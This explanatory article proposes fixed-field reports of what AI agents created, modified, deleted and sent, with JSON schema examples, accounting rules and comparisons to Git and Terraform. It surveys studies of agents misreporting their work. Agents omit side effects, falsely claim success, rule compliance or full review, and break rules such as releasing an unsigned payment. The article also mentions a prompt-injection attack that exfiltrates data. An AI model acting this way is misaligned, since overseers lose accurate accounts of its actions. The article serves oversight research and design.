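# Fixed-field reports of what an AI agent created, modified, deleted and sent

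## What is a fixed-field change report, and why ask an agent for one?

A fixed-field change report is a form that an AI agent fills in when it finishes a task, with separate fields for what it created, modified, deleted and sent. Some developers ask for this form instead of, or alongside, the short prose summary that agents normally write at the end. The report is meant to show what is different after the task, including changes that nobody asked for.

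An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as file editors, databases and email. The model only generates text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "list the files in this folder", which ordinary software then executes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software turns the user's request into a prompt and queries the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead. Bolin points out that the agent's output also includes any changes its tool calls made to the user's machine.

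So there are two accounts of the work. The software keeps an execution log, which records every tool call and its result, and the model writes a final report, which is its closing message about what it did. Few people read the log because it is long, and the agent chooses what goes into the much shorter report. The agent also may not have the whole log in view when it writes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length.

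Many tool calls, such as reading a file, change nothing. A state change is a lasting difference in files, records, settings or the outside world. A side effect is a state change that the user did not ask for or would not expect from the request. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, uses "side effect" more loosely for actions such as sending emails, deleting files, modifying external documents and expanding permissions, whether or not the user wanted them. OpenAI wants its models to minimize such effects and spare users bad surprises. The precautions it suggests for irreversible actions include clearly documenting what the agent executed, but it does not prescribe a format.

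### JSON, schemas and required fields

The format is often JSON, a plain-text notation for data that both people and programs can read. A fragment of a report on deletions might look like this:

```json
{
  "deleted": ["INV-0417 (1).pdf"],
  "duplicate_check": "not checked",
  "backup_location": null
}
```

The braces enclose an object, which pairs names with values. The square brackets enclose a list, which can hold any number of items, including none. The second value comes from an enum, a fixed set of permitted values. Here the developer might allow only "compared contents", "compared names" and "not checked". The last value, null, means "no value" in JSON. It could mean here that no backup exists or that the agent does not know of one, so the form's designer has to decide which.

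The report's design is written as a schema, a machine-readable definition of which fields an output has and which values each may take. The common standard is JSON Schema. According to *object*, a page of the standard's reference guide, every field is optional unless the developer lists it as required, so without that list even an empty object is valid. A required field set to null counts as present, but null is invalid wherever the schema calls for text.

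The fields in a change report should be required, because if the "deleted" field is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the agent deleted nothing or skipped the question. When the agent has to fill in the field and gives an empty list, it has stated that it deleted nothing. Optional fields do no harm in many other uses. In an example from Google's *Structured outputs*, a model extracts a cookie recipe from a paragraph of text, and the preparation time is optional. The source text gives no preparation time and the sample answer leaves it out, which misleads nobody.

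This runs against the usual advice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tells developers in its documentation to make fields optional where the task might not supply the information. That is sensible for recipes. With deletions there is always a true answer, even if the answer is "none"; the difficulty is that the agent may not know it. A developer can provide for that with an escape value, a permitted entry such as "unknown" or "not checked" that lets the model decline to answer. (Software has several ways of holding a model to a schema, and they differ in strictness.)

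### An example: archiving the invoices

Take an agent with access to a company's shared drive and email. A user asks it to archive last quarter's invoices in the drive and tell the finance lead. The agent does the following.

| What the agent did | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Created 1 folder for the archive | By implication |
| Created 1 index sheet listing the invoices | No |
| Moved 40 invoice files into the new folder | Yes |
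| Changed the sharing setting of the existing parent folder | No |
| Deleted 3 files that it took for duplicates | No |
| Sent 1 email to a list of 12 people | In part: the user named one person |
| Wrote a temporary script, used it and removed it | No |

None of this need be malicious or even careless. Perhaps the agent opened up the parent folder so that the people on the list could follow a link to the archive. It then signs off in prose:

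> Done! I've moved last quarter's 40 invoices into the archive and emailed finance to let them know.

All of that is true, but it covers only the move and the email. The user does not learn about the three deleted files, which may be hard to recover, or about the sharing setting, which may have changed who can see everything else in the parent folder. "Emailed finance" also sounds like what the user asked for, although the message went to eleven more people than intended.

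Here is the same ending as a form with four required fields, filled in honestly:

```json
{
  "created": ["folder: Finance/Archive 2026-Q3",
              "sheet: Q3 invoice index"],
  "modified": ["40 invoice files: moved to Finance/Archive 2026-Q3",
               "folder Finance: sharing changed from finance team to anyone with the link"],
  "deleted": ["INV-0417 (1).pdf", "INV-0422 (1).pdf", "INV-0431 (1).pdf"],
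  "sent": ["1 email to the finance mailing list (12 recipients)"]
}
```

The temporary script is in neither version. The developer's field definitions determine whether it belongs under "created", "deleted", both or nowhere, and the 40 moves raise a similar problem.

Ideally, an agent asks before it acts. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the reply OpenAI approves of proposes archiving them instead. A change report is for cases where the agent acted without asking.

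Developers already use templates of this kind, mostly narrower ones. The BMad Method, a set of instructions for coding agents with about 54,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, has the agent keep a "File List" in its working document, as skills.sh's *bmad-dev-story* (2026) shows. A company handbook page, *subagent prompts*, combines a "Changed files" line with a status line that is effectively an enum: done, done with concerns, needs context, or blocked. Hermes Agent, an agent program from Nous Research, can hand parts of a job to subagents. Its instructions for them, in the copy at Hugging Face's *delegate_tool.py*, tell them to summarize what they did, what they found, "any files you created or modified" and any issues. That template has no line for deletions, settings or messages, so a subagent could answer every item truthfully and still not mention the three missing invoices.

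### Who reads the report

The most obvious reader is the user, who wants to know whether the job is finished and whether anything needs undoing. Another is a reviewer who has to approve the work without having watched it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from real programming sessions and argue that developers often accept work after reading only the report. People also use an agent's change summary to decide what to inspect. A reviewer with the form above would probably go straight to the sharing setting, which the prose summary gives them no reason to check.

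The third reader is a program. Anthropic notes that agents return free-form text by default, which a developer must parse before using it in software. With named fields, the developer can write simple rules, such as holding the task for approval if "deleted" is not empty or alerting an administrator if "modified" mentions sharing. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) adds another use, in which one agent's output becomes formatted input for the next.

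That next agent has less to go on than any other reader. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, only a subagent's final summary enters the context of the agent that delegated the work in Hermes. The developer can attach a JSON schema to that summary. Hermes also writes a timestamped transcript of the subagent's tool calls and results, which is an execution log as defined above, but it deletes transcripts more than seven days old when it next delegates a task. After that, the summary may be all that remains. Suppose that a month later a second agent has to match payments to invoices and finds three payments without a file. It could trace them using the form, but with only a prose summary it would have to guess, and it might well conclude that the invoices never existed.

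### The case for the form and the case against it

A fixed-field report lets the developer decide what the agent must mention. In free prose the agent decides, and an agent that has just archived some invoices will tend to write about archiving invoices. In the coding sessions that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) covers, the average report left out about nine in ten of the agent's actions, though many of those will have changed nothing. If the report has a required field for deletions, the agent has to write something about them every time, even when the request had nothing to do with deletion.

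A fixed-field report also makes it easier to show that the agent misreported its changes. The prose summary doesn't mention deleted files, so it contains no false statement about them. An empty "deleted" list, however, is a claim that the agent deleted nothing, and someone with the execution log can show that it is wrong. Yang and colleagues make the related point that an evaluator who rewards only the absence of false claims ends up favouring omission. Required fields remove some of the incentive to omit changes, at least for the four kinds that the form covers.

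The objection is that an agent can fill in a field falsely. If the agent replaced the three file names in the completed form above with an empty list, the report would still be valid JSON and satisfy the schema, because the software checks the report against the schema, not the shared drive. The software would also accept "various files updated" under "modified", or an email under "sent" that the agent never sent.

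An agent can make such errors without meaning to deceive, because it may not have noticed what it did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed, or could harm, people's files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These cases went badly enough for someone to write them up, so the figure does not apply to ordinary tasks. But they do show a limit that no form can remove, since an agent cannot list a change that it did not recognise as one.

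An itemised report can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues, who found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 sampled reports, describe a coding agent that reported "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip. For one of the seven, a button on a chart, the agent had imported the tooltip's code but never put the tooltip in place, yet that entry looked just like the others. The makers of Hermes seem to expect such errors. In the tool description, as reproduced in an article on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, they warn the delegating agent that subagent summaries are "SELF-REPORTS, not verified facts". For actions with outside effects, they tell it to demand something checkable, such as a web address, an ID or a file path, and then to check it.

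A false form can do more damage than an incomplete prose summary. If the summary doesn't mention deletions, a reader who worries about them will know that the question is still open. But if the form's "deleted" list is empty when the agent did delete something, the reader will think that nothing was deleted, and a program that holds tasks for approval only when the list has entries will let the task through.

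Compulsory fields might bring to light changes that the agent would otherwise have left out, or they might draw empty, vague or made-up entries that make the report look complete. Both could happen, for different fields or different agents, and much depends on why the agent left the three deletions out of its prose. If it knew about them and thought they weren't worth a sentence, a direct question should be enough to get them reported. If they were no longer in its context when it wrote, it has to go back and look, admit that it doesn't know, or guess. And if it has learned in training that a clean ending earns approval, an empty list is the easiest thing to write.

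## What do free-form reports leave out?

A form with required fields is worth the trouble only if ordinary prose reports miss changes that matter. Researchers have compared prose reports with execution logs in two ways. Some check whether each logged action appears in the report, which reveals omissions. Others check whether the log supports each claim in the report, which reveals false statements. The two methods produce very different numbers, which are easy to confuse.

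### Counting what the report skips

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used logs from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions, with 355,942 tool calls in total, that developers recorded while working on their own projects. They took the agent's last message in each session as its report and had a small language model break it into separate claims, such as "all tests pass".

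Then they matched the claims to the log. If a claim named a file or a command, a program looked for the first log entry that contained the name. Rules like this settled 45.2% of the claims. A language model ruled on nearly all the others, working from a list of candidate actions from the same session. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches ÷ all logged actions)

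Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the mean was 0.906, which is the "nine in ten" given earlier.

Omission is this high largely because of how it is defined. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions must omit at least 0.93 of them, however good it is. If the invoice agent moved its files one at a time, "I've moved last quarter's 40 invoices" counts as reporting one move and omitting 39.

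The 0.906 also covers reading and searching, and an unmentioned search counts as much as an unmentioned deletion, so the figure is not the rate at which reports omit side effects. Only 0.3% of the tool calls were commands that fit a pattern for irreversible operations, such as recursive deletes and forced pushes.

Their other measure has the same weakness. They gave a model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and compared that list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the list misses actions or includes wrong ones. The mean was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. But a report that named every change and no searches would also score badly, even though it would satisfy most users.

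Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that one of their own checks failed. A human coder judged 99 claims without seeing the verdicts a model had given, and the two agreed on 56%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.185. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported by the log, while the human marked 36%. The human rejected "Pushed changes to remote", for example, because the log contained no push. Since the model mostly erred in the agent's favour, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that true omission is, if anything, higher than 0.906. They draw no conclusion from their count of unsupported claims, which depends directly on the model's verdicts.

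In 2,327 sessions where the agent had also stated a plan, the researchers compared the order of action types in the plan, the log and the report. When the agent stuck to its plan, the report resembled the log. The further the agent strayed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). An agent that reports this way will tend to leave out unplanned steps, and side effects are often unplanned. However, the comparison uses only types of action, so it cannot show that a report omitted any particular change.

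### When the change did damage

Counting only harmful changes gives a far smaller number. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents database jobs that contained hazards, such as freeing disk space on a nearly full server. They identified the damage by comparing the database before and after the task (a state diff), then checked the agent's report against it. In at least 4% of the reports they wrote after doing damage, agents left out or denied the change. In 17% of the damaging trials, the agent ran out of turns before reporting, a problem that no report format can solve.

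The 4% is a lower bound, because the scoring program also passes some misleading reports. All the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so stronger agents might do better or worse. A bigger difficulty is that the task itself often called for the damage. With the databases in their default setup, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of one table in more than half of the trials with permanent loss. Most of those trials came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on the list. An agent reporting on that cleanup has a clear reason to mention the table, while the invoice agent had no such reason to mention the sharing setting, since nobody had asked about sharing.

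The evidence on incidental side effects like these is thin, but it suggests that agents omit them much more often. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested what happens when a planted file has the same name as a code library, which can make the agent's program run the file by accident. This happened in 62 trials. Agents remarked on a risk at some point in 46 of them but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In at least 33 trials, therefore, the agent remarked on a risk but left the security issue out of its report. A direct question is most likely to help in cases like these.

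### Reports that mention the act and still mislead

Leaving an act out is different from describing it in a way that hides what was wrong with it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, make it possible to separate the two. They built 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent cannot fully reach its goal without breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a payment that still lacks a signature. In the runs that matter here, the software told the agent to see the job through and sent it back to work, up to six times, if it stopped early. A language model then sorted the final reports that followed 178 violations. Added up over the 12 models, the results are:

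| Content of the final report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Claims that the agent kept the rule | 60 |
| Describes the act without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Discloses the violation and justifies it | 43 |
| Discloses the violation | 24 |
| Leaves the violation out | 2 |

Nearly two thirds of these reports failed to disclose the violation, but only two simply left it out, so a list of changes couldn't fix most of these failures.

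Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, released a grant payment that had only one of the two required signatures. It used an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned. The model reported, "I proceeded with the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation." A reader can tell that money went out, but has to know the procedure to see the problem. An entry under "sent" reading "1 grant payment" would add nothing, because the form has no field for whether the agent had permission.

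It is less clear whether fixed fields would prevent the false claims of compliance. In one run, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and its report listed the update as "still a draft". A required "sent" field would at least have made the agent state what it had sent, but an agent that writes "still a draft" in prose might fill in that field falsely too.

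These proportions come from an unusual sample, which Lee and colleagues drew from tasks on which the same model had kept the rule when nobody pressed it to finish. The violation was also the step that completed the task, so the agent could hardly report on the task without mentioning it. That probably explains why only two of the 178 reports left it out, so that figure is weak evidence of how often reports omit deleted duplicates or temporary scripts. Models also differed a great deal. Gemma 4 26B claimed compliance after 12 of its 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so after none of its 10. The judging model sorted reports fairly consistently, with two passes over 21 runs agreeing on the type of report 86% of the time.

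### Real work, false claims

Yang and colleagues instead checked the claims that reports make. In a sample also drawn from SWE-chat, they found that 37% of reports contained an unfaithful claim. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them. The lack of a test was not enough on its own to make a claim unfaithful. Omissions did not count, so the invoice agent's two-line summary would have passed.

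To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they coded a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent overstated success by saying that a task was complete or a feature worked when the records did not establish it. The agent misstated whether or when it had done something, or what a particular action had changed, in only 13 claims (3.8%).

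The researchers' method of finding these cases favours claims about success, because users will complain about a fix that doesn't work but not about a deletion they have never heard of. The 69.3% therefore applies only to false claims that users catch, and comparing it with the number of unlisted changes cannot show which problem is bigger.

An agent can do real work and still report it falsely. In one case, a user wanted changes delivered to a pull request (a proposed set of code changes awaiting review). The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had created a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed under the expected branch name, which had no effect because it was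 still using the wrong repository. It finally found the contributor's copy, pushed there and checked that the pull request had received the merge.

Each step before "Done" had succeeded, so checking only for failed commands would have found nothing wrong. A change form might have helped a little. An accurate entry under "created" would have named a new branch in the main repository, and a reader who knew where the pull request came from could have spotted the mistake. But the form would not have made the agent check the pull request, and it has no field that "Done" would contradict.

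Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares reports with their logs. Its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for a plain request to the same model.

### Claims about reading everything

Agents also overstate how thoroughly they have reviewed material. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, including a security audit of 100 files and the vetting of 240 mathematical proofs. The eight proprietary models could have read all the material, since it fitted within each one's context window. The prompts asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. The study generously counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had entered the agent's context.

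Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported having read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra, working on a set of 221 code files, accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

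Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material under review. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while runs that touched every file missed 32.4%. Requiring the agents to use subagents improved coverage, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that claimed completeness or hid the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers used large collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against generalising to all agent tasks. Reading also changes no state, so a change report has no place for it. In about half of the study's incomplete runs, the agents answered falsely when asked directly about the scope of their work. A required field is also a direct question, so it may draw false answers too.

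### Which of these failures can a change form address?

Agents' descriptions of their code changes give a rough idea of how free-form reports go wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions agents wrote for their pull requests with the code they had changed. Among 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all, 45.4% claimed changes the agent had not made, 22.0% left out significant changes and 18.8% were placeholder or generic text. Such descriptions were a small minority. An automatic score flagged 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests as badly inconsistent, though it caught only about half of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample.

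A change form should help most with omitted changes (the 22.0%), at least for the kinds of change it covers. The deleted invoices, the new sharing setting and the stray branch in the main repository are all examples. How much a developer gains will depend on the agent. Omitted changes made up 52.8% of the mismatches for Cursor, a coding tool, while 74.0% of those for GitHub Copilot were claims of changes that never happened. The form helps less with such claims, or with generic text, because an agent can also fill it with invented or vague entries.

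The form does not cover false claims of success. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. A complete and accurate list of changes would not have exposed the error. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, study a related failure in which an agent cannot open a file it needs, uses another source or guesses, and reports the task as completed. If the user had asked for a summary of that file, the form would correctly list one new document under "created", but the reader could not tell that its contents came from another source or a guess.

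## What counts as created, modified, deleted or sent?

The developer needs to define the four categories before any agent can fill them in correctly, because two honest agents could archive the same invoices and report it differently. One might list the 40 moved files under "modified". The other might count each move as a deletion from the old folder and a creation in the new one, adding 40 deletions and 40 creations to its report. A reviewer looking for three invoices that were really lost would then have to find them among 43 deletions.

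### Net and event accounts

A net account compares the end of the task with the start. Let S be the set of items (files, folders, records) that existed when the agent began and E the set that exists when it finishes. Then:

- created = items in E that are not in S
- deleted = items in S that are not in E
- modified = items in both whose content, location or settings differ

An event account lists every operation in order, so the same item can appear several times. For the invoice task the two accounts look like this:

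| What the agent did | Net account | Event account |
|---|---|---|
| Made the archive folder | 1 created | 1 created |
| Made the index sheet | 1 created | 1 created |
| Moved the invoices | 40 modified | 40 modified |
| Changed the sharing of the parent folder | 1 modified | 1 modified |
| Deleted supposed duplicates | 3 deleted | 3 deleted |
| Wrote, used and removed a script | nothing | 1 created, 1 deleted |
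| Emailed the finance list | 1 sent | 1 sent |
| **Total** | **2 created, 41 modified, 3 deleted, 1 sent** | **3 created, 41 modified, 4 deleted, 1 sent** |

SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, offers both kinds of account. *cdc.fn_cdc_get_net_changes_&lt;capture_instance&gt; (Transact-SQL)* documents a function that returns one result for each changed row of a table. If someone inserts a row and then updates it, the function returns a single row with the latest values. If they delete the new row instead, the function returns nothing, just as the net account above omits the script. A companion function returns every change, according to the tutorial *SQL Server*.

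The net account is usually better for a user who wants to know what to keep, fix or undo. It is shorter, and the user can confirm most of it by comparing the drive before and after. But it leaves out changes that the agent made and then reversed, even if they caused harm. Suppose the agent had opened the Finance folder to anyone with the link and restored the old setting an hour later. The net account would show no change to the folder, although a stranger might have copied files in the meantime. A developer can deal with this by requiring the agent to also report any change that exposed data or interrupted a service, even if the agent later reversed it.

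### How existing software divides changes

Programmers had to settle similar questions long before agents wrote reports. Git, which keeps the history of a project's files, has a status command that compares the current files with the last saved version, so it reports net changes. Git's manual lists a letter for each kind of difference: A for added, M for modified and D for deleted, but also R for renamed, C for copied and T for a change of file type.

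HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written description. It finishes with a line such as "1 added, 0 changed, 0 destroyed", which is probably the closest thing to a change report in everyday use. Like an empty list in a required field, the zeros show that nothing was changed or destroyed. HashiCorp's *Machine-readable UI Output Reference* lists eight possible actions behind these three counts: no-op, create, read, update, replace, delete, move and import. A replacement adds one to both "added" and "destroyed", so someone who reads only the counts can't tell whether Terraform rebuilt one server or made a new one and removed another.

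ActivityStreams is a vocabulary for describing what people do on social websites, published by W3C, the web's main standards body. Each record describes a single event, and undoing something is a separate event. Besides Create, Update and Delete, the vocabulary includes Move, which can name both the origin and the target, and Remove, for taking a note out of a folder. W3C points out that it has no way to describe what an update changed, so "Sally updated her note" is a complete record, though about as uninformative as "various files updated".

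The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, classifies tools before the agent calls them rather than classifying changes afterwards. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines a read-only tool as one that doesn't create, update or delete data in any system. For other tools, another hint separates destructive updates from purely additive ones. If a tool has no hints, the client (the program that connects the agent to it) should assume the tool can modify and destroy data.

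These are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even an accurate hint describes what a tool can do, which may be much more than it did in a particular call. Software therefore can't build a change report from hints, but it can use trusted ones for a rough check. If the agent called only read-only tools, every field should be empty. The charter of a Model Context Protocol working group lists labels on tool responses as an open question. Such labels could describe what a single call did, which would be much closer to a change report.

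| Convention | What it describes | Nearest categories | Moves and renames | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git status | Differences between versions | Added, modified, deleted | Separate code | None |
| Terraform | Planned or completed changes | Added, changed, destroyed | Separate action, without its own count | None |
| ActivityStreams | Single events | Create, Update, Delete | Separate activity | No "send" activity; items can have recipients |
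| Model Context Protocol hints | What a tool can do | Additive or destructive | None | A hint for contact with outside systems, which also covers web search |

Git and Terraform apply their rules mechanically, but an agent has to use judgement to apply written rules, often after a long task. That is a good reason to keep the rules few and simple.

### Rules for the hard cases

Whether a move or rename counts as one change or two depends on what identifies the item. If a file is identified by its path, moving it counts as deleting one item and creating another. Similarly, Microsoft's net-changes function reports a deletion and an insertion when someone changes a row's unique identifier. Git can instead recognise a rename by comparing the files' contents, and it gives the pair a similarity score such as R100.

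In a change report, a move or rename should count as one modification, with the old and new locations in the entry, because the user still has the file. A copy counts as a creation. Moving something to the trash counts as a deletion, even if the user can still recover it. Similarly, "delete" in the older Activity Streams schema implies permanent destruction but doesn't require it. The entry should show whether the item was moved to the trash or permanently destroyed.

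**Overwriting.** Saving over a file can destroy as much as deleting it. Suppose the archive folder had already existed and contained a different INV-0417.pdf, and the agent replaced it when moving the new file there. A comparison by path would show one changed file at that location, although the user had lost a whole document. A new version of the same document should count as modified, and the entry should say "overwrite" if no earlier version survives. If an unrelated document replaces the file, the report should list the old one under "deleted".

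**Changed permissions** count as modifications too, although the file's contents stay the same. The entry needs both the old setting and the new one, because "sharing changed" doesn't show whether more or fewer people now have access. Counting these changes is harder because files on many shared drives inherit the sharing settings of their folder, so sharing the Finance folder more widely may have exposed thousands of documents. It is more practical to count the one setting the agent changed and describe its reach in words. Similarly, a folder shouldn't count as modified just because files moved in or out of it.

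**Bulk changes.** To avoid dozens of nearly identical entries, the agent can group changes that have the same action, reason, origin and destination, provided that it gives an exact count and enough detail for someone to find every item. Git's status command also groups by default: it shows a new folder as one line without listing the files inside. Deletions are worth listing individually, at least up to a few dozen, because the user may have no folder left in which to look them up.

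**Files produced by another program.** If an agent runs a command that writes hundreds of files, the report should include them, grouped if necessary, because the agent started the program that wrote them. The report can reasonably leave out temporary and rebuildable files, much as Git hides files that match a project's ignore list unless the user asks to see them. The developer should write a similar list before the task, because an agent that chooses its own exceptions could leave out anything. If the agent doesn't know what a program changed, it should be able to enter a value such as "not checked".

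**Failed and partial actions.** A net account should leave out attempts that changed nothing. If the agent moved 25 invoices before the connection failed, the report should list those 25. A half-made item counts as created because it exists, but the report should mark it as incomplete. Terraform marks such an object as "tainted" and plans to replace it.

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether an action succeeded. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to build or improve other agents. One task called for a ledger in which each action moves from queued to claimed, applied and completed, or can be marked "uncertain", "blocked" or "cancelled". In one of the task's test cases, a remote system carries out a write but the response is lost. The agent is supposed to find out what the remote system lacks before it uploads anything again. If an agent can't check after a lost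 response, its change report should list the change as uncertain. If the report leaves the change out, someone may repeat an action that had already worked.

**Work by subagents.** The user gave the task to one agent and may not know that others took part, so the main report should include subagents' changes and identify which agent made each one. ActivityStreams has an "actor" property for this. If the main agent and a subagent both list the same change, the main agent should count it once.

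Copying a subagent's report is risky. Wang and colleagues found that in 13 of the 33 editing runs where a builder delivered something, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. Those agents had just been modified and often only partly worked, so the rate for an established subagent may be much lower.

Changes by other people don't belong in the report, although they will show up if someone compares the drive before and after. Terraform reports them separately as "drift".

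### Why "sent" is different

The other three fields describe the state of things that the user can usually still inspect. "Sent" describes information that has gone to someone else, who can read, copy or forward it whatever the user does next, so this field counts events even in a net account. If the agent sends an email and then a second one asking people to ignore the first, the report counts two emails sent. Deletions can be just as final, and *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) labels both deletions and outward sends as irreversible.

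A sent message may also leave no trace in the files. Comparing the shared drive before and after the invoice task would reveal the deleted invoices but not the email. The mail system probably kept a copy of the email, but if an agent submits a web form or posts data to another company's service, the only local record may be the execution log.

On the form, "sent" can mean any information that the agent delivered, or caused a system to deliver, to a person or an outside service. A draft counts as created because nobody has received it. A message scheduled for tomorrow hasn't been sent yet, but the user may want to stop it, so it needs an entry under "other". Publishing a page counts as sending if other people can see it.

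Automatic messages count as sent if the agent's action caused them. Sharing a folder with a colleague may trigger an invitation, and moving a calendar event may notify every guest. These messages are easy to miss because the log might show only the sharing or editing call, with no send action. If the agent doesn't know whether a notification went out, it should say so in the entry for the edit.

Who received the messages often matters more than how many there were, as with the invoice agent's single email. An entry under "sent" should therefore name the recipients or give the list and its size.

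Web searches are the hardest case, because every query sends some text to an outside company. Listing every query would make a sent email hard to notice, but leaving them all out would miss any private data the agent put into a query or web address. The Model Context Protocol post describes attacks in which instructions hidden in a web page or calendar event trick an agent into sending private data out. A sensible compromise is to report only the queries and other web requests that contained the user's files, messages or personal details.

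### Changes that fit none of the four

Some lasting effects are neither items on a drive nor messages. An agent may leave a process running, use up a monthly allowance or book a meeting room. A payment to a named recipient could go under "sent", like the grant payment that Lee and colleagues describe, but a rented server that charges by the hour doesn't clearly fit any field. HashiCorp faced a similar problem with operations that don't create, update or delete anything, and Terraform has a separate message type for these "actions".

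An "other" field gives the agent somewhere to put such effects. Without it, even an honest agent has to leave them out or force them into the wrong category. But an agent can also use "other" for changes that belong elsewhere. If it lists a deletion under "other", a program that checks only the "deleted" field will miss it. The field's description should therefore list its main uses (spending, running processes, scheduled actions, bookings) and state that the more specific fields take priority.

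If one kind of entry often appears under "other", it may deserve its own field. A useful test comes from the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, who ask what a client would do differently if it had a proposed hint. An agent that often buys things should probably have a "spent" field, because someone will want to limit its spending. A separate field for bookings adds little if nobody would treat them differently from other entries.

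### A basic schema

The schema below has five required fields. Each contains a list of entries, and every entry has the same five parts. The definition of an entry appears once, at the bottom, and applies to all five lists.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "created":  { "type": "array", "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/entry" } },
    "modified": { "type": "array", "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/entry" } },
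    "deleted":  { "type": "array", "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/entry" } },
    "sent":     { "type": "array", "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/entry" } },
    "other":    { "type": "array", "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/entry" } }
  },
  "required": ["created", "modified", "deleted", "sent", "other"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "$defs": {
    "entry": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
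        "identifier": { "type": "string" },
        "location":   { "type": "string" },
        "action":     { "type": "string" },
        "count":      { "type": "integer" },
        "reason":     { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["identifier", "location", "action", "count", "reason"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }
}
```

The identifier is a name or ID that someone can look up. The location is a folder, a system or, for a message, its recipients. Here is the form for the invoice task, under the net account:

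```json
{
  "created": [
    { "identifier": "Archive 2026-Q3", "location": "Finance",
      "action": "create folder", "count": 1,
      "reason": "to hold the archived invoices" },
    { "identifier": "Q3 invoice index", "location": "Finance/Archive 2026-Q3",
      "action": "create sheet", "count": 1,
      "reason": "to list the invoices; not requested" }
  ],
  "modified": [
    { "identifier": "all remaining Q3 invoice files",
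      "location": "from Finance/Invoices to Finance/Archive 2026-Q3",
      "action": "move", "count": 40, "reason": "requested" },
    { "identifier": "Finance", "location": "shared drive",
      "action": "change sharing from finance team to anyone with the link",
      "count": 1,
      "reason": "so that recipients could open the archive; not requested" }
  ],
  "deleted": [
    { "identifier": "INV-0417 (1).pdf", "location": "Finance/Invoices",
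      "action": "delete permanently", "count": 1,
      "reason": "looked like a duplicate; contents not compared" },
    { "identifier": "INV-0422 (1).pdf", "location": "Finance/Invoices",
      "action": "delete permanently", "count": 1,
      "reason": "looked like a duplicate; contents not compared" },
    { "identifier": "INV-0431 (1).pdf", "location": "Finance/Invoices",
      "action": "delete permanently", "count": 1,
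      "reason": "looked like a duplicate; contents not compared" }
  ],
  "sent": [
    { "identifier": "email: Q3 invoices archived",
      "location": "finance mailing list (12 recipients)",
      "action": "send email", "count": 1,
      "reason": "to tell the finance lead; the list was not requested" }
  ],
  "other": []
}
```

The counts total 2 created, 41 modified, 3 deleted and 1 sent. "Modified" has only two entries, so a program that limits how much an agent may change should add up the counts instead of counting the entries.

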